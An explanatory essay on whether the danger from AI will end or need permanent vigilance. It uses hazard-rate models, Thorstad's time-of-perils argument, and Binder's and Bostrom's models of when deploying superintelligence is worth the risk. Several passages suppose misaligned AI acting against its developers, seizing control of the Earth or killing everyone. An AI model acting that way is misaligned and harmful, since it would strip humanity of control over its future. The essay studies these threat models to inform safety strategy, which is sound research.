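# How expecting the danger from AI to end, or never to end, changes strategy

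## What does it mean for the danger from AI to end?

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as people losing control over their own future. Researchers disagree widely about how large this risk is, and they also disagree about how long it will last. Some expect a one-time exit, meaning an event or settlement after which the risk is very low and stays low without exceptional effort. Others expect permanent vigilance, in which people manage the risk indefinitely because it would rise again if they stopped.

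The two expectations differ over what would happen if the effort to keep AI safe stopped. If inspectors were visiting every large data centre in 2100, and nothing had gone badly wrong for fifty years, either expectation could still be right. The danger would have ended if the inspectors could all go home and the world would stay just as safe. If the danger would return within a few years of their leaving, humanity would be living under permanent vigilance.

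### Hazard rates and the chance of survival

The standard way to make this precise is to use the hazard rate from survival analysis, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might slow an AI developer down, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year produces a cumulative risk of 0.12, and so a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened before then.

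Over longer periods, the total risk grows far larger than the yearly risk. A constant hazard of 1% a year adds up to 1 over a century, so the chance of surviving the century is e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance falls to about 14% for two centuries and less than 1% for five.

An acute risk period is a stretch in which the hazard rate is unusually high. To illustrate how high people fear it could go, Gan borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, AI developed at full speed might go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually everything in eighteen months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control during that time. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, or an average hazard rate of nearly 8% a month. At 1% a year, the same cumulative risk would take about 139 years to build up. The 75% is a judgement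 rather than a measurement.

### The finite-area test

Cumulative risk is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that survival for ever, meaning until some natural limit intervenes, is possible only if that area is finite. A constant hazard rate above zero, however small, makes this impossible because the area grows without limit.

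A hazard that keeps falling can pass without ever reaching zero, even if people have to work every year to bring it down. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years. The total hazard over all time is then 0.01 × 50 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.72, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.

Falling is not sufficient, though. The speed of the fall matters too, as a few invented curves show.

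| Hazard rate | Cumulative risk, first century | Chance of surviving the century | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 1.00 | 37% | 0 |
| 1% a year, halving every 50 years | 0.54 | 58% | 49% |
| 1% a year, down to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on | 0.55 | 58% | 0 |
| 1% a year for 30 years, then nothing | 0.30 | 74% | 74% |

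The two declining curves are nearly indistinguishable for the first hundred years, so someone living then could not tell from experience which one they were on. By year 1,000 the chance of having survived is 49% on the halving curve and 22% on the slower one, where it keeps falling towards zero. The test is a way to classify possible futures, but people can't use it to find out which kind they are in.

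It can also be too strict. A constant hazard of one in a million a year fails it, though most people would call that the end of the danger. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) gives a more extreme example: if humanity could last another trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%.

That essay is a commentary on the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is the source of the usual term for an end to the danger, "existential security". Ord defines it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", where existential risk covers anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The risk need not be zero. He compares a risk held at 1% a century, under which humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, with one that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, which gives humanity a better than 90%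 chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The definition of existential security describes how risk changes over time but doesn't specify how much work that takes, so existential security need not be a one-time exit from danger. Ord suggests that a constant amount of effort could keep reducing risk, because understanding and institutions built in one century go on helping in the next. In that case, a world would have existential security while remaining permanently vigilant.

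Suppose, however, that an inspection regime holds the risk at zero while it works, but has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any year, and that each collapse carries a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before someone rebuilds the regime. Collapses alone then create a hazard of 0.01% a year, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and no chance of surviving forever. Vigilance passes the finite-area test only if it keeps getting more reliable or if lapses keep getting less deadly.

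### State risk and transition risk

Risk can accumulate in two ways. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent there, while transition risk, which Nick Bostrom calls step risk, comes from passing to a new condition and need not grow with the time taken. Asteroids are the stock example of state risk, since without a way to deflect them, an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Gan compares the two kinds of risk to the dangers of mountaineering, some of which come with each day spent high up and others with each stretch climbed. Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work, and Ord later took it up.

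In Gan's account, slowing AI development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous.

The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides on their paper, give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post on Bostrom's book, reports that he also judged the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. Gan's model includes both state and transition risk. That seems right for any period in which powerful systems are already in use, because a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions at any time, whether or not anyone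 is training a successor.

Classifying a danger as state risk or transition risk does not settle whether it ends. A state risk ends when people leave the state, and transition risk recurs for as long as there are transitions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is an experiment with some chance of killing everyone. If AI progress is an endless series of stronger models, and the risk per model does not shrink towards zero, then the area under the curve is infinite even though all of the risk is transition risk.

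### Four positions that people run together

The claim that the danger from AI will end can mean at least three things, and there are two versions of the claim that it will not.

One view is that the danger will end as a by-product of growing wealth and technology. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces seven reasons the researcher Carl Shulman gives for expecting the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. For instance, cheap detection and sterilisation would defeat biological threats, settlements in space would survive a local disaster, and aligned AI (AI that does what its makers intend) would block threats from misaligned AI. His last reason is that advanced technology makes very stable arrangements possible, and the world will probably keep changing until it falls into one.

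That last argument depends on the yearly chance of reaching a permanently safe arrangement, which nobody knows. If that chance is 2% and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, safety comes first about two times in three. If the chance of reaching safety is only 0.1%, it comes first about one time in eleven. A stable arrangement could also be a bad one, and Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the idea that the present danger is temporary, but they concede the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that its supporters have mostly asserted it without much argument.

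A different view is that the danger ends because someone ends it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses the phrase "acute risk period" in this sense. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, humanity would first need to end the acute risk period, and then need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Ending the acute risk period would require a risk-mitigating technology, and MIRI thought the most likely source was an artificial general intelligence (AGI) given a limited set of scientific and engineering tasks. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still wrote of "ending the acute risk period", but by then one of its aims was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

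It is not entirely clear that MIRI's 2017 plan describes an exit. The plan lists fully solving the alignment problem as one thing people might do during the stable period. So for some years people would be able to build dangerous systems without having a general method for building safe ones, and something would have to stop them. The plan describes an exit if the risk-mitigating technology can do this unattended. If a group of people has to keep operating it, the danger would no longer be acute, but it would still have to be guarded against.

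The danger could also last for decades or longer and then end without any single act ending it. Ord's picture is close to this. In an interview about the book, he told Andy Fitch to imagine humanity walking along a narrow ledge, a uniquely dangerous part of its journey, and spoke of surviving "the next few centuries". The danger ends once many people have, over time, built up a set of lasting safeguards. Until then, it demands much the same work as a danger that never ends, and the risk accumulates. On the last line of the table, thirty years at 1% a year reduces humanity's chances by about a quarter.

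Finally, people might never end the danger and only keep it in check. Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* uses the line that eternal vigilance is the price of liberty as one of its epigraphs. Keeping the danger in check can mean reducing it continually, as on the halving curve, or holding it at a constant, tolerable level. Only a constant level guarantees eventual catastrophe, but critics of permanent vigilance sometimes argue as though that were the only version.

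### Were nuclear weapons a passage or a permanent condition?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, and people cite them both to argue that the danger from AI will end and to argue that it won't. Ord dates the start of the precipice to the atomic bomb, which makes the bomb's arrival the beginning of a temporary period. He also compares humanity's present situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which *Book review The Precipice* describes as a week on the brink followed by recovery into a more stable state. But the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them still exist, and the risk of their use rises and falls with relations between the countries that own them. On that view, a permanent state risk began in 1945.

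The historical record does little to settle this question. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the hazard had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 44%; at 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and a modest difference in prior opinion would outweigh that. It is even weaker evidence about whether the hazard is heading towards zero.

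By the definitions above, nuclear weapons have so far been a case of permanent vigilance. Few people believe that deterrence, arms control and the guarding of fissile material could all lapse without the risk rising. The acute period of the missile crisis ended within days but the underlying danger continued, so the end of an acute risk period is not by itself an exit. The need for vigilance may still turn out to be temporary. One of Shulman's seven reasons is that advanced technology could protect neutral countries from the effects of nuclear winter, in which case the existential part of the danger would end even though the weapons still existed.

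The comparison with nuclear weapons may not fully apply to AI, because Shulman expects aligned AI to police misaligned AI, whereas a nuclear arsenal can deter another arsenal but cannot be used to inspect or dismantle it. If he is right, there is a way to end the danger from AI that did not exist for nuclear weapons. But if the policing systems themselves need watching, the nuclear case is the better guide.

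### The strategies each expectation is said to favour

People who expect the danger to end tend to argue that a high risk for a few years is acceptable in exchange for lasting safety. They are more willing to hurry, and to back one decisive act even if few people have consented to it. They would also spend most of the available money on preventing catastrophe before the danger ends. People who expect to need permanent vigilance tend to argue for a low risk every year, institutions that outlast their founders, arrangements that later generations will accept as legitimate, and the capacity to recover when prevention fails.

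These claims still need to be tested, and some of the links already look weak. Hurrying shortens the time spent in a dangerous state but does not in itself make a dangerous step safer, so someone who expects the danger to end may have good reason to go slowly. Expecting the danger to end by itself gives nobody a reason to end it by force. And if the danger takes fifty years to end, it will outlast most of the governments and companies now managing it, so even someone who firmly believes it will end needs institutions that can last that long.

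## Is reducing risk now worth more if the danger will end?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high risk of human extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable, though it is natural to expect the opposite. If the danger continues, people will probably lose in a later century whatever they save in this one. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and his argument covers existential risk from every source, including AI. The published version, *High risk, low reward*, uses the same model.

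### If the risk stays high

Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The cut is therefore worth f × v, whatever r is. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. In both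 cases, the cut is worth 0.1v, or a tenth of a century.

Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one extra century, or v. Pessimists should value a cut of one percentage point less than optimists do, since it is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth 0.5v, and if it grows with the square of the time, 4.5v. He also considers a permanent cut. Reducing the risk by 90% in every future century is worth 45v, while the same reduction for this century alone is worth 0.9v, so if the danger never ends, making a safeguard permanent can make it 50 times as valuable.

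### If the risk falls

The assumption that changes the result most is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and a much lower r_l after that. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

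f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe,

where V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is never more than f × v, so any very large value must come from the second. That term multiplies three things: the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and the value of the safe future.

The table applies the formula to a 10% cut when the risk is 20% a century.

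| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the risk falls to 0.01% a century once the danger ends, humanity would then last about 10,000 more centuries on average. If the danger ends after this century, raising the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points is worth 200v, which is 2,000 times what it is worth if the danger never ends. If the danger lasts ten centuries, people who survive this one have only a 13% chance of surviving the other nine, and the value drops to 27v.

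The argument that reducing risk now is extremely valuable therefore holds only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life is likely afterwards, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

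A short danger also reverses the conclusion about pessimism. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N, so for a danger lasting two centuries, a higher present risk makes a 10% cut more valuable up to r = 50%. People who think AI is very dangerous usually expect the worst of the danger within decades, so they can consistently believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it now is very valuable.

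The formula has no term for the effort needed to keep the later risk low. A world where permanent vigilance held the risk at 0.01% a century would therefore count as safe, and a cut today would still be worth 200v, minus any value lost by maintaining the vigilance. The cut becomes nearly worthless when the later risk stays high, whether or not anyone is guarding against it.

The later risk also has to be low from every source. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 10% from AI and about 3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. If the danger from AI ended in 2100 but the other two continued at 3% a century each, the 10% cut would be worth about 0.33v instead of 200v. In these calculations, an end to the danger from AI is worth so much only if it ends most other dangers too.

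### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

*High risk, low reward* disputes the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad considers three answers: that humanity will become wiser, that risk will peak and then decline as societies grow richer and buy more safety, and that people will settle other planets.

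He finds the first too vague. Greater unity between countries, for instance, might lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But some countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would raise the stakes for each by a factor of at most twenty, while the fall from 20% to 0.01% in the table is a factor of 2,000. Settlements in space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 over the next century. An AI that could take control of the Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too.

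Thorstad does not assess the argument that matters most here, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions this possibility in a footnote and says the question is too large for his paper. His doubts therefore count much more against the other routes to safety than against this one.

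Space settlement is one of Carl Shulman's seven reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero. He also argues that wealth and technology will make civilisation immune to natural disasters, and that cheap local production will shorten supply chains so that industry can regrow after a disruption. Thorstad's objection to near-term space settlement doesn't apply to the other six reasons. Those are plausible but only briefly argued, and several depend on defensive technology staying ahead of new weapons.

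Shulman adds that if the chance of reaching a safe state is better than even, the expected lifespan of civilisation is nearly as long, in orders of magnitude, as if safety were certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% a century for ever and a 50% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected length of the future is then about 5,000 centuries, because civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries on average if the risk is low. Averaging the two risks first gives about 10% a century, which wrongly suggests a future of about nine centuries.

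This shows that the future may be long, but not that reducing risk now is worth much. In the example, the risk in each possible world is constant, so a 10% cut is worth 0.1v in both. Someone who multiplied the average reduction in risk, one percentage point, by the average length of the future would get 50v, which is 500 times too high, because they would be combining the danger of one world with the long future of the other. A cut has very high value only in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later, so the relevant credence is that we live in such a world.

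### How small a credence is enough?

Even a small credence that the danger will end soon and leave little later risk can matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after this century, with a later risk of 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut is then worth about 2.1v, or 21 times what it would be worth if the danger certainly never ended. The two possibilities would contribute equally to the cut's value if the chance of the danger ending were about one in 2,000.

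Thorstad accepts that a small credence in the hypothesis that the danger will end can be enough, but thinks even a small credence needs a positive argument. For the hypothesis to be true, a risk that has risen recently must fall steeply and then stay low. If the risk rose again every few centuries, the later future would lose most of its value.

In *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, lists 18 premises that the AI version of the case for overwhelming value may need. He suggests that anyone relying on this case alone would be acting on a probability below 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, giving each a 75% chance would make the whole case 0.56% likely, and giving each 50% would make it 0.00038% likely. On Thorstad's figures, a 0.56% chance would still add about 1.1v to the value of the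 cut, while a 0.00038% chance would add almost nothing. Bernard warns that these percentages are only illustrations, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary.

They also understate the chance that the danger will end. Only five of the premises are about the risk falling and staying low. Aligned AI must be able to solve other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, remain aligned indefinitely and stay out of the hands of bad actors, and there must be no unknown dangers it cannot handle. If each of these premises has a 75% chance of being true, and we again treat them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 24%. At 50% each, it is 3%. The other premises concern how high the risk is now, whether the future would be good and how much future lives count, so someone could reject several of them and still expect the danger to end.

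### Is a century the right unit?

Another reply to Thorstad is that measuring risk by the century can make a temporary danger look permanent. Suppose the first superhuman AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, there is no other danger beforehand, and each century there is a 10% chance that someone builds it. The risk over the next century is then 2%, and if nobody has built it after 500 years, the risk over the following century will still be 2%. But the danger ends the first time someone builds such an AI safely.

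If the 2% risk were permanent, a 10% cut this century would be worth 0.1v. But a 10% cut in the risk of the transition itself adds two percentage points to the chance of a very long future. If the risk afterwards is 0.01% a century, that is worth about 200v. This assumes the safety work lasts until it is needed. If people forget it after a century, it has only a 10% chance of being useful and is worth about 20v.

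The reply shows that uncertainty about when a transition will happen is no evidence against the danger ending with it. It doesn't show that there is only one such transition, or that the transition leaves no danger behind. Nuclear weapons also arrived at a particular moment, and the danger from them has continued.

### Rethink Priorities' twenty scenarios

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, rebuilt the model in years instead of centuries and varied how long a reduction in risk lasts. He examined twenty scenarios, combining four paths for risk with five for the value of each year. In one worked example, the risk is 20% over the next century and then 0.01% a year, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth as much as about 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If the risk stayed at its initial yearly rate, the same reduction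 would be worth only about 2.5 years.

The next table gives some of his results for a much smaller action, which cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world in 2023.

| Path of risk | Constant yearly value | Value grows linearly | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 54,600 |
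| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 44,100 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.56 |

If each future year has the same value, the action is about 18 times as valuable when the danger ends. If value grows cubically, which is how researchers model expansion into space, the action is about 160,000 times as valuable, because humanity has to survive for a long time to benefit from the growth. The result therefore depends as much on what people think the future will contain as on whether the danger ends. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the modelling, also emphasises that the value is vast only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions.

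The exponential decline makes reducing risk now worth barely more than it is under constant risk, so, at least with Muñoz Morán's settings, a gradual fall in risk adds much less value than a sharp one. A second dangerous period lowers the value of the five-year action by about 18%. But if the reduction lasts for 2,000 years and yearly value is constant, a second period raises its value by about 22%, presumably because the reduction helps in both periods. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions can reduce risk for more than 50 years.

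### Concentrating effort and protecting living people

Expecting the danger to end is a good reason to concentrate effort before then, but that means acting now only if the end is near. If the danger lasts ten centuries, cutting the risk by 10% in the seventh century adds as much to the chance of reaching safety as cutting it by 10% in the first, so expecting a distant end gives no special priority to this century. Many people who expect the danger from AI to end expect this within decades, so for them, concentrating effort before the end means acting now. If the risk will stay high forever, each century's cut is worth about the same to the people alive at the time, and there is more reason to spread the effort out and make its effects last.

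The case for protecting people now alive is the same whether the danger ends in 2100 or never. In Thorstad's example, the 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Counting only the value of this century, that is worth 0.02v. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the cut saves 160 million lives in expectation. This part of the benefit grows with the risk, so it gives pessimists more reason to act than optimists.

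*High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify for the sake of people alive today. Bernard suggests that such work may be about as cost-effective as programmes in global health or farmed animal welfare, counting only the next few generations. So someone who expects the danger from AI never to end can still have good reason to pay to reduce it, but has to compare that spending with other ways of helping people.

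## How large a temporary risk is worth taking for lasting safety?

Someone who expects the danger from AI to end may be able to end it sooner by doing something dangerous. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could protect humanity from pandemics, wars and other AI systems if it does what its makers intend, but it could kill everyone if it doesn't. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk of building it (transition risk), but prolongs humanity's exposure to the other dangers (state risk).

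Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder with a minimal model of this trade, published in 2021. With plausible inputs, the risk worth taking for humanity's survival is small, often around 1%. Bostrom's own paper contains a far higher figure, 97%. The figures differ mostly because of whose survival counts and whether waiting is an option.

### Binder's model

Suppose there is a constant hazard h of extinction from everything except superintelligence. Deploying a superintelligence carries a one-off risk p of extinction, and safety research reduces p at a proportional rate r, so that p = p₀e^(−rt) after t years. If deployment goes well, the danger is over for good. The chance of reaching safety by deploying after t years is then

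e^(−ht) × (1 − p),

which is the chance of surviving until deployment multiplied by the chance that deployment goes well.

Waiting another year reduces the deployment risk by about r × p. It also costs about h × (1 − p), because a catastrophe during that year makes a difference only if the deployment would have gone well. The gain and the cost are equal when

p = h/(h + r).

While the risk is above this level, waiting improves humanity's chances. Once the risk has fallen to this level, more waiting makes them worse.

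If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and deployment risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until deployment risk reaches about 1%. When deployment risk is 20%, waiting another year lowers it by two percentage points, while the background hazard lowers the chance of reaching safety by 0.08 points. Someone who starts from 20% should therefore wait about 30 years, which gives humanity a 96% chance of reaching safety, compared with 80% for deploying at once.

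| Background hazard | Acceptable risk if r = 1% a year | r = 10% a year | r = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% a year | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% a year | 50% | 9% | 2% |

Fast safety progress lowers the acceptable risk because even a short wait makes deployment much safer. If research never makes the system safer, the acceptable risk is 100%, because a constant hazard will eventually cause extinction and any chance of escape is better than none. But this follows only if nothing matters except whether humanity ever reaches safety. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence, and those years have no value in the model.

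Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers add up to about 0.06% a year. With r at 10%, that makes the acceptable risk about 0.6%. If deploying a superintelligence today carried all of the 10% risk that Ord attributes to AI, the best wait would be about 28 years. These numbers are uncertain because nobody has measured r or has a reliable way to measure p.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

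A government that expects a nuclear war might face a 1% chance of destruction each year, even if humanity's annual chance of extinction is only 0.1%. If it cares only about its own survival, it will deploy AI once the risk from deployment falls to about 9%. That takes about eight years instead of thirty if the risk starts at 20%, and it lowers humanity's chance of reaching safety from 96% to 90%. Fear that a more careless rival will deploy first can also shorten the wait, and arguments for racing start from this fear.

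Sharing safety techniques can therefore backfire. Suppose the government's system carries a 12% risk, and a newly published technique cuts this to 8%. The government now deploys immediately, at about eight times the risk that would be best for humanity. If the government would otherwise have waited three years and deployed at 9%, the technique helped slightly. But if someone more cautious would otherwise have waited until the risk was near 1% and still deployed first, the technique did harm.

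### If some of the danger remains

Binder assumes that a successful deployment ends the danger completely. If it instead reduces the hazard from h₀ to a constant h₁ above zero, humanity has no chance of surviving for ever, whenever it deploys, so a different aim is needed. A natural one is to maximise the expected time until extinction, which after a successful deployment is 1/h₁ years.

Another year's wait now adds one year of survival and makes deployment safer, which is worth r × p/h₁. It costs h₀ × (1 − p)/h₁. These balance when

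p = (h₀ − h₁)/(h₀ + r).

Neither Binder nor Bostrom applies this formula to extinction, although Bostrom derives one of the same form for the deaths of individuals.

If deployment removes half of the background hazard, the acceptable risk is half what it would be if deployment removed all of it. If it removes none, no risk of extinction is worth taking. But the formula counts only survival. Deploying a system that left the hazard unchanged might still be worth some risk for its other benefits, or as a necessary step towards a later system that would reduce it.

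An arrangement that people must maintain forever can justify almost as much temporary risk as a perfect exit. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and r at 10%, the acceptable risk is 0.99% for a perfect exit and 0.89% for an arrangement whose lapses leave a hazard of 0.01% a year. People who expect permanent vigilance and people who expect a one-time exit should therefore accept similar temporary risks, as long as they agree on how far the hazard will fall and vigilance is not too burdensome.

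A longer future barely changes the balance between deploying and waiting, because a failed deployment and a catastrophe while people wait would both destroy that future. Making it longer therefore increases both losses in the same proportion. In Thorstad's model, by contrast, a cut in present risk could be worth 2,000 times as much if the danger ended.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom asks what timing for superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves the interests of possible future generations for another paper. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone now alive will die of something else without superintelligence.

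Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up, and successful surgery would bring many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model offers only two choices, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. With it, he assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

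(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%.

The 97% limit depends largely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence left people with 60 years to live instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The limit also assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. Under Bostrom's formulas, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers it from 97% to about 44%.

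The test also assumes that only average life expectancy matters. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would approve of such a launch, so average life expectancy must leave out something they care about.

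### Waiting for a safer operation

Waiting may make a launch safer, just as a patient may be able to wait for a better surgeon. Once Bostrom allows for this, the acceptable risk usually falls a long way. He assumes that people with 40 years left face a 2.5% yearly risk of death before the launch and 0.07% after a successful one. With no safety progress, the formula from the last part again gives an acceptable risk of 97%. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 19%.

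Everyone now alive is in the same position as the frightened government discussed earlier. An individual's chance of dying this year is 25 times the 0.1% used above for humanity's extinction, so someone who cares only about living people can reasonably accept much more risk. The next table gives the best delays from Bostrom's paper for various starting risks, and the acceptable risk his formula implies.

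| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk | Best delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast, because the safety work is soon done, and if progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk falls only a little.

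Different assumptions about the value of life change these delays only moderately. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding a preference for the next few decades of life over equally long periods centuries away raises it to 8.4 years, at which point the launch carries a 21% risk.

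The urgency of deploying AGI comes almost entirely from ordinary death, so medical progress could reduce it greatly. In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI is available now and carries an 80% risk. The best pause before deploying it is 6.3 years at present death rates, but 18 years if medical advances have already lowered death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

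### Short pauses before deployment

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to it. Once it exists, they can test the real system, run it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

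In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today. The risk falls by 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. In each case, the pause ends when the risk begins to fall more slowly.

The first 1.3 years of a pause remove slightly less than half of the risk, so a system that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone still has a 26% chance at launch. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching then can be the best choice for the people now alive, but by the extinction formula a 26% risk would be far too high unless the background hazard were several per cent a year.

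Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment. Getting there quickly can add to the risk. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. After a further pause of 1.3 years, the launch would carry a risk of about 16%. If decision-makers could bring AGI forward to today, the best plan for existing people would be to do so and launch after the same pause, at a risk of 26%. They would accept ten more percentage points of risk to get the benefits ten years sooner.

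Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can distinguish terrible systems from passable ones, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In the scenario with AGI available today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster later progress, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify launching early. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change their decisions.

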